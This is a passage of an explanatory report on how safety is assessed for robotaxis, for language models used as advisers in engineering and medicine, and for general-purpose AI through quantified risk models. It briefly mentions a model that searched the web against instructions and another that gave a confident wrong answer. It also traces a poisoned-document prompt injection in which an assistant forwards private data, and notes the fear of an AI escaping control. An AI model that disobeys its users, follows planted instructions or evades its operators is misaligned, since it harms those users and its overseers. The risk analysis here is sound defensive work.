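These figures apply only within Waymo's operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars may drive, including streets, speeds, weather and time of day. Engineers class Waymo's system as Level 4, meaning that it needs no human supervision within that domain. The published comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas that get little snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

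The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 3% above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to remove the human specialists from its cars in Denver, which gets snow, and had begun adapting its sixth-generation system to a new Hyundai model. Its Phoenix record is some evidence of how carefully the company works, but it includes no driving in snow.

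The software also changes within the same cities. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which breaks the rule that the software must stay the same while miles are counted. The company drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a single release would have to stay unchanged for about 16 months to cover RAND's 275 million miles, and no developer would leave known faults in place for that long. Injury crashes are a better basis for checking updates. Over a month's driving, about 17 million miles, human drivers would have 63 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars would have 11 at their past rate, so a release that made the cars much worse would show up quickly.

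Waymo's average reduction in injury crashes has been steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, close to the present 82%. But the average can stay steady despite a flaw that rarely hurts anyone, because crash statistics leave out violations that hurt nobody, even those a traffic inspector would see at once. In 2025 Waymo cars kept passing school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. One drove on while a pupil was crossing in Austin, where the school district recorded 19 violations. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December to fix the software. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after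 Waymo said it had installed it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

### Hazards without a fault

The engineering standards for cars divide the subject by the kind of problem. The table applies them to a robotaxi:

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems | A short circuit disables the brakes |
| ISO 21448 | Harm when everything works as designed, but the design is not good enough | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
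| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components, including their data and training | The training images contain few people in wheelchairs |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole automated vehicle | The developer argues, with evidence, that the car can operate without a driver |

ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508. Analysts score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure, or how often the car is in the relevant situation (1 to 4), and controllability, or how hard it would be for the driver to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard combines the scores in a table, which is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower totals are rated "quality management" (QM), meaning that ordinary quality control is enough.

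A component with a QM rating can still contribute to harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a driver-assistance feature that steers while the driver's hands are off the wheel, though the driver must keep watching the road. The feature is meant for divided highways with clear lane markings, and an AI perception component checks whether the car is on such a road. If the component wrongly identifies the road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car cannot steer itself, even though no part has failed.

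The team of engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. They scored its severity and controllability at 2 each, so by the standard's table the exposure score must have been 2 or lower. Even when exposure is low, ISO 21448 requires further analysis of any hazard that could injure someone and that a driver might not avoid. The team then traced the error to a gap in what the model had learned, and proposed a second kind of sensing to confirm that the car is on a permitted road.

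The example is an illustration, since the team assumed, without measuring it, that the remaining risk was above the acceptable limit. Its logic is sound, though. The QM rating depends on an assumption about the driver, much as Boeing's category for MCAS depended on an assumption about pilots. Nobody can take the wheel in a robotaxi, so controllability has to get the worst score.

Under ISO 21448, analysts list the conditions that could trigger a hazard, test the car in them, and search for conditions not yet on the list. Deciding whether the car is safe enough still requires a limit on the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues describe several principles that the standard accepts for setting this limit, including the British test of reasonable practicability and a comparison with human drivers.

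### Positive risk balance

A self-driving car has a *positive risk balance* if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. A German government commission on the ethics of automated driving adopted this test in 2017, and Waymo tries to measure the balance in its comparisons. The test is appealing because a car that passes it saves lives.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University and a main author of UL 4600, has argued for years that an average is the wrong test, because it can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose that human drivers kill six car occupants and four pedestrians over a given distance, and that driverless cars would kill two occupants and six pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from ten to eight, but deaths among pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, would rise by 50%.

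Koopman also points out that the law does not judge people by their averages. A driver who runs a red light and injures someone cannot use twenty years of careful driving as a defense, and a regulator recalls a car with a dangerous defect even if the model is safer than most. The school-bus violations illustrate this. RAND's calculations also show that when a company first asks to put its cars on the road, nobody knows whether they will prevent more deaths than they cause. Infobae quotes Koopman's complaint that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down rare failures.

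Waymo's data address the objection about pedestrians, at least for its own cars. They were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers, and in nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65. The IIHS study had only three crashes with cyclists, and its ratio of 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, is too uncertain to support or contradict Waymo's result for cyclists. Anyone using the test can remove the objection by requiring that each group of road users be safer, but this takes more miles because each group has fewer crashes.

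Supporters of early deployment also argue that delay leads to avoidable deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The result applies if the cars are in fact slightly safer, which is uncertain before launch.

The companies have largely conceded the points about negligence and defects. Waymo says its crash comparison does not establish that its cars are safe enough, and that it decides this for each software release through its safety case. A positive risk balance is then one condition among several. Koopman's objections are strong reasons not to treat it as the only condition, but they give no reason to license a car that fails to meet it.

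### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was then Waymo's main rival. It braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as an impact on the side of the car, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company stopped running driverless cars.

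Cruise was unlikely to discover this flaw in advance just by driving more miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without drivers, and it told NHTSA in the recall that a similar collision might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5% and 39%.

A fleet with a good average could have Cruise's flaw, dragging people it has run over, and still pass the positive-risk-balance test. Waymo's human benchmark for serious-injury crashes in San Francisco is 0.39 per million miles, and its own rate there is 0.02. If Waymo's cars had the flaw, at the more frequent of the two rates, their serious-injury crash rate would rise sixfold to about 0.12, which is still about 70% below the benchmark.

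Nobody outside Cruise could calculate the balance for its actual fleet, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but without the mileage they could not calculate a crash rate.

The standards would have done better only if someone had considered the right scenario. ISO 26262 did not cover the problem, because the software worked as designed but had the wrong information. An analysis under ISO 21448 could have caught it by including a case in which another car throws a pedestrian in front of the robotaxi. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that this happened to a Waymo in August 2026. The Waymo slowed, and the pedestrian died.

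Analysts could have identified the hazard without imagining that exact sequence, by asking what the car should do after it hits anything and whether its software can always locate the person. Pulling over after a collision is normally good practice, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but the designers needed an exception for a person who might be underneath. A simple rule would have been enough: after contact with a person, the car stays still until a human has checked.

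Cruise's first accounts to officials also left out or obscured the dragging, and California's regulators accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Neither method is reliable when a company withholds information like this. NHTSA's crash data come from the companies' own reports, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions they read. A safety case also depends on what the developer chooses to disclose, unless an outsider can inspect the recordings.

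### What the UN, Britain and the EU require

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous cars on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical texts under two treaties. Under one, a 1958 agreement, members accept each other's approvals, so a car made in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the other, a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

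Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations and tests are credible, provide evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, record safety data in the car and report on the system's performance in service. These rules take the standards-aligned approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, notes that they rely on a safety case and set no single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs' records of the forum's discussions describe relying more on safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark.

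The new global rules still compare the car with a human driver, but only qualitatively. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the car must match or exceed a "competent" human driver. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, but nobody has a crash rate for competent drivers alone, so a manufacturer has to argue scenario by scenario that its car meets the standard.

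Britain backed the UN rules and has its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to publish safety principles. These must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer because of them. The second aim is a positive risk balance, required in addition to the first.

The EU's AI Act leaves cars to vehicle law, as it now leaves machinery to machinery law. An EU regulation of 2022 on fully automated vehicles requires a safety management system and reports on vehicles in service. It gives one death in ten million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable limit, but allows manufacturers to justify another measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death. At the average speed of 25 miles per hour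 that RAND assumed, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo's fleet had driven by June 2026. A manufacturer applying for its first approval therefore has to rely on simulation, track tests and argument.

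## Language models as advisers in engineering and medicine

Waymo's cars drive the same streets every day, so analysts can count their crashes and compare them with other drivers'. A language model, an AI system that writes answers to questions, may never get the same question twice. When an engineer asks one for a wire size, or a patient asks what a rash means, a person decides what to do with the answer, and usually nobody records whether it was right. That person needs to know how far to trust the answer, and anyone who reviews the work later needs to see why they trusted it.

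### A probability made from three scores

In late 2025 an aerospace engineer with twenty years in the industry proposed online a way to put a number on that trust. The idea comes from how aerospace engineers treat their own computer models. If an aerodynamic model matches wind-tunnel data to within 5% between Mach 0.7 and 0.85, they trust it in that range and treat anything outside it as extrapolation. The engineer wanted language models to come with similar limits, and suggested scoring each answer on three questions and multiplying the scores:

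| Question | Whether a patient's symptoms mean Lyme disease | Minimum wire gauge for a 20-amp circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training data cover the topic? | 95% | 95% |
| Is the question close to that data? | 25% | 95% |
| Does the answer stay the same on repeating or rewording the question? | 50% | 95% |
| Product | 12% | 86% |

The engineer calls the values illustrative and acknowledges that the three factors are not independent. When a topic is common in the training data, most questions about it resemble something in the data, and answers tend to be stable.

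Suppose each score is the probability that a condition holds, and the answer is right only if all three conditions hold. As with the reactor pumps, the probability that the answer is right then depends on how much the failures overlap. If they overlap as much as possible, it equals the lowest score, which is 25% for Lyme disease and 95% for the wire. If they overlap as little as possible, it is 0% for Lyme disease and 85% for the wire.

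There is a more basic difficulty. The engineer defines confidence as the probability that the answer is correct, so the three scores are three estimates of the same thing. A doctor who hears from three colleagues that a diagnosis is 95% likely does not conclude that it is 86% likely. If the colleagues relied on different evidence, the doctor should become more confident. For three independent clues, the rule is

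combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃) / b²

where each o is the odds implied by one score, and b is the odds that the model's answers are right in general. Each score already includes b, so the formula takes out the two extra copies. For Lyme disease the odds are 19 to 1, 1 to 3 and 1 to 1. If half of the model's answers are right, b is 1 and the combined odds are 6.3 to 1, or 86%.

| How the scores combine | Lyme disease | Wire gauge |
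|---|---|---|
| Three independent conditions (the engineer's rule) | 12% | 86% |
| Three conditions whose failures overlap as much as possible | 25% | 95% |
| Three conditions whose failures overlap as little as possible | 0% | 85% |
| Three independent clues, when half of the model's answers are right | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| Three independent clues, when 90% of its answers are right | 7% | 99% |

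The same three scores can therefore mean that the Lyme answer is almost certainly wrong or probably right. For the wire gauge, the chance of an error ranges from about one in seven to one in 6,900. No answer can score above 86% under the engineer's rule, because the top mark on each question is 95%.

A reviewer could accept the three questions because their answers are reasons that someone can check. The symptoms of Lyme disease fit several other illnesses, which is enough to justify the engineer's advice to see a doctor. To accept the 86%, the reviewer would need to know that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 86% of the answers given that score are right. Someone would have to check a sample of such answers. If 86 out of 100 were right, the true share would probably lie between 78% and 92%.

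### A test on eight sports leagues

The first two scores depend on what is in the training data, which AI companies rarely publish. In a follow-up, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, the engineer looked for signs of reliability that an ordinary user could observe. The main question was the total playing time, in hours, of a sports league's season ending in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime. No website lists the answer, so a model had to find the number of games and the length of each, then calculate the total. The engineer worked out the true answers by hand.

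The test covered eight leagues, from America's National Football League to the Finnish women's basketball league, and four models: Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. Each model answered five times per league in each of two runs, giving 320 answers. The engineer started a new conversation for every question and turned off the models' memory, because memory made the replies artificially alike. Another 320 simpler questions, described below, brought the total to 640.

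About 93% of the answers were within 10% of the truth, and 79% were within 2%. The engineer also asked each model how confident it was, but stated confidence didn't help identify the bad answers. It explained 2% of the variation in accuracy across the 64 groups of five answers (an R² of 0.02). Gemini, for example, gave one answer that was off by almost 30% and stated 90% confidence in it.

Calibration alone would not have fixed this. If answers within 2% count as right, a model that reported 79% confidence every time would have been perfectly calibrated on this test, but its user would still not have known which answers to check. A useful confidence score has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

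Stability did much better. The engineer measured it as one minus the standard deviation of the five answers divided by their mean, and it explained 94% of the variation in accuracy. Part of this strong relationship is arithmetic, however. Suppose the true answer is 1,000 hours:

| Five answers | Average accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct, one of 1,100 | 98% | 96% |
| Four correct, one of 1,300 | 94% | 87% |
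| All five 1,300 | 70% | 100% |

When four answers are right and one is wrong, a bigger error lowers both measures, so the points fall almost on a straight line. Several of the test's worst results followed this pattern. For example, two models each gave one answer for the National Football League that counted the whole length of a game, including breaks, instead of the playing time. Repetition is good at exposing occasional errors like these, but it cannot expose an error the model makes every time, which is a systematic failure in the sense used for software.

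The test contained such errors too. The five groups farthest from the trend all concerned the two most obscure leagues, and in four of them the model's answers were more consistent than accurate. In some groups, the model guessed the number of games instead of looking it up, and guessed too high each time. The engineer calls this "a dangerous and misleading failure mode".

To check whether a league was missing from a model's training data, the engineer turned off web search and asked the model a simpler question, the winning score in the league's final game, for five different years. If the model declined to answer, the engineer took this as a sign that the league was missing and dropped that group. Stability explained 99.5% of the variation in the 52 remaining groups. In practice, a user would ask a few easy questions with search off, avoid using the model for that topic if it cannot answer,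 and otherwise ask the real question five times.

The filter works only with models that decline questions they can't answer. Gemini never declined a question about a year inside its training period, even for leagues it repeatedly got wrong, and it answered 69% of the questions about a year after that period. Grok sometimes searched the web after being told not to.

The engineer developed the procedure on half of the data and tested it on the other half, where the largest error in predicted accuracy was 3.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence about wiring or medicine, because the second half used the same leagues and the same question, and consisted of repeat runs of two of the models and two runs of Grok. The answers were also all numbers, which can be "3% off" in a way that a diagnosis can't. The engineer suggests comparing the meanings of the replies instead, and describes the whole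 test as exploratory.

### Whether a guarantee survives new questions

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that comes closer to what a reviewer would want, because it carries a mathematical guarantee. The model gives a set of possible answers, and the method sets how large the set must be to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers.
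2. For each, calculate a score for how strange the right answer looks to the model. This could be one minus the probability that the model gave it.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold.
4. For a new question, list every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the list contains the right answer. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, but a poor model produces longer lists.

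A stricter guarantee requires more questions with known answers. The method needs at least 999 to miss the right answer at most once in 1,000 times, and at least 99,999 to miss it at most once in 100,000. The guarantee is also an average. Suppose that 90% of the known questions are routine and 10% are unusual, and that the lists contain the right answer for 95% of the routine ones and 45% of the unusual ones. The average is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. In a specialist clinic where half of the questions are unusual, the lists would contain the right answer only 70% of the time.

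Researchers have confirmed that the standard method can fail in this way and proposed repairs. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to known questions whose wording resembles the new ones. On a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, this weighting kept the promised coverage better than the standard method when the subjects changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses changes in the mix of groups, like the clinic's. In its test on detecting false statements by language models, the standard method hit its target on average, but its results varied more across mixes than those of the paper's method.

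The repaired guarantees depend on new assumptions. For example, the method for handling changing mixes of questions needs a program that reliably estimates which group a question belongs to. In the clinic, unusual questions would count about nine times as much as routine ones, so the method would work if the clinic had enough unusual questions with known answers. Weighting could not help with a kind of question for which the clinic had no known answers. The model may also change after somebody sets the threshold, a problem that *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines.

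A reviewer who receives a conformal guarantee should therefore ask where the questions with known answers came from, just as a regulator would ask which warehouses a forklift camera was tested in. An engineering firm that has logged a few thousand of its own questions and checked the answers can make a defensible claim about its routine work, but it cannot extend that claim to its first question about a new alloy.

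### NASA's grades for computer models

Engineers relied on computer models long before language models existed, and NASA has a standard for deciding how far to trust a computer model. It issued the first version in 2008, partly in response to the findings on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), does not produce a probability that a model's result is right.

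Users first place the model on a grid. One axis shows how bad a wrong decision could be, from negligible to catastrophic. The other shows how much the decision depends on the model, which may only supplement ample flight data or may be the only source of information. If a wrong decision could kill somebody and at least about half of the evidence comes from the model, the standard should apply in full.

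They then grade the model and its results from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. Five concern how the developers built the model, and six concern how somebody used it for the decision at hand. These four are the closest to the aerospace engineer's three questions:

| Factor | Grade 1 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | Developers can informally trace some of the data | Developers can trace all of the data to the real system, with acceptable accuracy |
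| Validation | The idea behind the model fits the problem | Results match measurements of the real system over its whole operating range |
| Use assessment | The model suits the purpose, but nobody has used it this way before | The use is within the tested range and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| Results robustness | Analysts have a qualitative idea of what the result is sensitive to | Analysts know the sensitivity to most parameters |

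Grade 0 means "insufficient evidence". Under the standard, users should not combine the grades, because the factors are largely independent. A decision-maker therefore sees a 0 for data pedigree next to a 3 for technical review, whereas the engineer's 12% does not show which of the three scores was low.

A language model would do badly on this scale. If its maker keeps the training data secret, data pedigree gets a 0. Validation above grade 1 requires that the developers first wrote a specification that fits the problem. No such specification exists for a chatbot's answers about wiring, so a strict assessor could grade validation 0 however well the model did in tests. Asking the same question five times would also do little for the robustness grade, which concerns what happens when the inputs change. Rewording the question, as the engineer originally proposed, would be a better test.

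The grades also have weaknesses. Terms such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently similar" require judgment, and two models with the same grades could be wrong at very different rates. Under the standard, a model can match test data only if their uncertainty ranges overlap, and a model with a wider range meets this condition more easily. The programme has to define in advance how close a match it needs.

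In the handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026) explains how to apply the scale to AI. If an AI model predicts how a real system will behave, for instance as a fast substitute for a physics simulation, assessors can often treat it like any other statistical model. They should look mainly at the data, and developers should show that they had enough of it, that it included abnormal conditions, that the model did not learn coincidental patterns, and that the data were not so clean that the model would perform poorly on real, noisy inputs. NASA leaves generative chatbots largely outside the scale and tells users to apply criteria from the AI field instead. It also warns that a model may be difficult or impossible to evaluate if assessors cannot see its training data.

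### The drug regulator's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, faces the same question when a drug company submits evidence that an AI model helped to produce. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular use, based on collected evidence. The guidance takes its first steps from ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for simulations of medical devices, which adapted several ideas from NASA's standard.

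The framework has seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it, then assesses the risk. It writes a plan for showing that the model is credible in that role, carries it out, and documents the results and any departures from the plan. Finally, it decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

Suppose a model predicts which volunteers in a drug trial are unlikely to have a dangerous reaction and can go home rather than stay in hospital overnight. If the model alone decides, and a wrong prediction could be fatal, the risk is high and the FDA would expect strict testing. If every volunteer also has a blood test that would reveal the reaction in time, the decision depends less on the model and the company needs less evidence that the model is reliable. The company's testing plan can include measures such as the share of dangerous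 reactions that the model missed. But the FDA's framework has no formula for turning a level of risk into a required error rate, so the company and the FDA have to agree on the rate.

The guidance was still a draft on 24 August 2026, according to the law firm Covington's note *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and no final version seems to have appeared since. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer have both left, which makes the pace of its AI work uncertain. Regulators have moved faster on other rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), the FDA and its European counterpart agreed on guiding principles in January 2026. The same month, regulators adopted ICH M15, an international guideline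 on modelling in drug development that covers AI models.

The draft does not cover AI that a company uses only to run its operations more efficiently, such as by drafting documents, if this cannot affect patients, drug quality or study results. But documents can affect quality. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write drug specifications and manufacturing procedures. Inspectors found gaps in its process validation. Its staff reportedly said they had not known of the requirement because the AI had not mentioned it, so the documents needed review by someone who knew the rules.

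American policy also relies on expert readers in medicine. Whether the FDA treats advice software for clinicians as a medical device depends partly on whether a professional can evaluate its output independently, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA raised the concern that patients are less able to do this. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

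The paper suggests evaluating these devices somewhat as hospitals evaluate doctors. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) explains the reasoning. Testers cannot cover every input to a device that accepts open-ended questions, so they would examine its medical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm its performance in realistic clinical conditions. The comparison with doctors is flawed because an examiner who sees a doctor handle a hard case can assume that the doctor knows the basics, but language models' abilities are less consistent. In the sports test, ChatGPT-5-mini did worse on America's most popular league than on some much smaller ones, and it never gave the correct winning score for the 2023 final, even when the engineer asked repeatedly.

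The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would include clinicians reviewing a sample of the device's answers. These reviews could supply the numbers that the pre-approval tests cannot. By the rule for failure-free tests, if clinicians found no dangerous errors in 3,000 randomly chosen answers, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is dangerous. The sample would come from real use, so it would match the questions that patients ask. However, the count would start again whenever the supplier changed the underlying model. The FDA has asked manufacturers how they would detect such a change.

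## General-purpose AI: quantified risk models

Clinicians can review a sample of a medical chatbot's answers and count the dangerous ones, because such mistakes are common enough to appear in the sample. Nobody can do this for the gravest harms feared from general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that can do many different tasks. A model that explains computer security to a hospital's staff can also help a gang break into the hospital's network. Experts also worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or that a future system could escape its operators' control. One such event could kill thousands of people, so regulators cannot wait until enough have happened to count.

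AI developers mostly manage these risks with if-then rules. They test a model for a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software, and add protections once its score passes a set point. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that these rules rely on measures of ability rather than risk, so a developer who follows them cannot say how much a protection lowers the risk or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Many of the team work at SaferAI, a French non-profit and one of several groups that have proposed estimating the risk itself, with methods descended from the Reactor Safety Study.

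### PRA for AI

A reactor analyst can start from drawings of the plant and ask how each part might fail, but no such drawings exist for a language model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from four aspects of the system: its capabilities (what it can do, such as planning), its domain knowledge of dangerous subjects (such as how pathogens work), its affordances (the means it has to act, such as internet access), and its impact domains (where harm could occur, such as people's health or the power grid).

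Assessors imagine each aspect in turn at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. They look for harm from success as well as from failure. A model with wide knowledge might devise a new scam that works, while one with a faulty understanding of cause and effect might give disastrous advice to a nuclear plant. They can also consider aspects in combination, since skill in reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network may be harmless separately and dangerous together.

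They then trace pathways from the system to a harm. One of the framework's examples concerns an AI assistant that looks up stored documents before it answers:

| Element of the pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its own store |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker submits a document that contains hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The assistant processes the document and stores it |
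| Propagation | An ordinary question later causes the assistant to retrieve it |
| Hazard close to the harm | The assistant follows the instructions and forwards private data |
| Terminal aspect | People's privacy and security |

Assessors can also work backwards from the leak to its causes, as in a fault tree. They then choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, most of them a factor of ten wide. A spreadsheet converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of the conversion table looks like this:

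| Severity | Deaths, at least | Risk level if the chance is 1 in 10 or more | Risk level if it is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Risk level if it is 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Tragic | 20 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Severe | 700 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 9 | 8 | 6 |

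Invented figures can show how the rating would work for the poisoned document, which Wisakanto and colleagues do not rate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attacker plants such a document within a year, a 20% chance that the assistant then follows its instructions, and a 30% chance that no other control stops the data from leaving. The probability of a leak is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%. If the leak costs $20 million, it falls in the lowest severity level, and the table gives a risk level of 4. A $300 million leak is one severity level higher, but if it is a tenth as likely, its risk level is also 4.

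The assessor must write down the evidence for each of these probabilities. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor records that figure and judges how closely the test resembles real use. Team members estimate separately and compare their reasons when they disagree. If they still disagree, they use the highest well-argued estimate.

A report card then shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects. This keeps the worst pathway visible, but it doesn't add pathways together. A system with one pathway like the poisoned document gets the same score as a system with a hundred. If each pathway had a 3% chance of causing a leak in a year, independently of the others, the system with a hundred would have a 95% chance of at least one leak. A separate grid counts the scenarios in each cell, so readers can still see the difference.

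The conversion table is a risk matrix, and Cox showed that risk matrices in general can rank risks in the wrong order. Here, a 15% chance of 50,000 deaths (7,500 expected deaths) gets level 8, while a one in 12,000 chance of a billion deaths (about 83,000 expected deaths) gets level 7. The likelihood scale also has no band between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, where aviation's limit of one in a billion would fall.

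Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands because they think precise probabilities for unprecedented events would be spurious. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they aim to cover many hazards roughly. In 2025, their spreadsheet was an early version undergoing its first user tests. The project's website, PRA for AI, warns that assessors may give inconsistent estimates and that rapid AI progress may quickly make an assessment out of date.

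### SaferAI's ransomware model

SaferAI covers fewer scenarios in more detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define the risk from one kind of attack as a product of four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Analysts first estimate each factor assuming attackers get no useful help from AI, using records of past attacks and a specialist's review. They then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability.

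SaferAI built nine such models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to spying by states, and had a panel of human experts estimate the effect of AI in one of them. In that model, attackers in the middle of a five-level skill scale break into a small business through internet-facing software, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand payment. SaferAI takes the steps of the attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. These include getting in, gaining higher privileges, moving to other computers, taking data out and, for ransomware, encrypting the files.

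The model counts an attack as successful only if every step succeeds, so the computer multiplies the steps' probabilities. Experts estimate each probability given that the attackers have completed the previous step, because the steps, like the reactor's pumps, may not be independent.

SaferAI links its risk models to AI through two tests of hacking ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI must detect, exploit or repair. In October 2025 the leading scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. SaferAI picked five tasks of rising difficulty from each test. It asked the experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve all tasks up to the difficulty of a given one.

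SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model had ten factors with five levels of AI ability each, so every expert had to make 50 judgments. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were, as a percentage, that the truth lay in that range. They worked alone first, discussed their reasons online with experienced forecasters as facilitators, and then estimated again. This is a form of structured expert elicitation, which tries to get independent judgments before people can influence one another.

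A computer then fits a probability curve to each judgment. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Taking all the values from one expert keeps that person's optimism or pessimism consistent through the whole calculation. The Reactor Safety Study similarly used repeated draws to estimate the uncertainty in its answer.

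Small changes to the factors compound in such a product. Suppose an attack has six steps and attackers without AI complete each one half the time, so 1.6% of attempts succeed. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 60%, 4.7% of attempts succeed, three times as many. If AI also leads to 30% more attackers, 30% more attempts by each and 20% more damage per success, yearly damage rises sixfold. Errors compound in the same way. Few colleagues would notice if an expert estimated 60% when the truth was 50%, but the same error at every step makes the final answer three times too high.

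### How far the experts disagreed

The nine experts expected the total risk to rise steadily as AI solved harder tasks. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI.

A few very high estimates pulled up the average. Murray and colleagues report that the mean of the combined estimates was above the 75th percentile, so more than three quarters of the simulated results were below the mean. Suppose eight experts expect an AI model to cause $1 billion of damage a year and one expects $100 billion. The average is $12 billion. A regulator that applied a $5 billion limit to the average would block the model's release, although eight of the nine experts think the risk is well below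 that limit.

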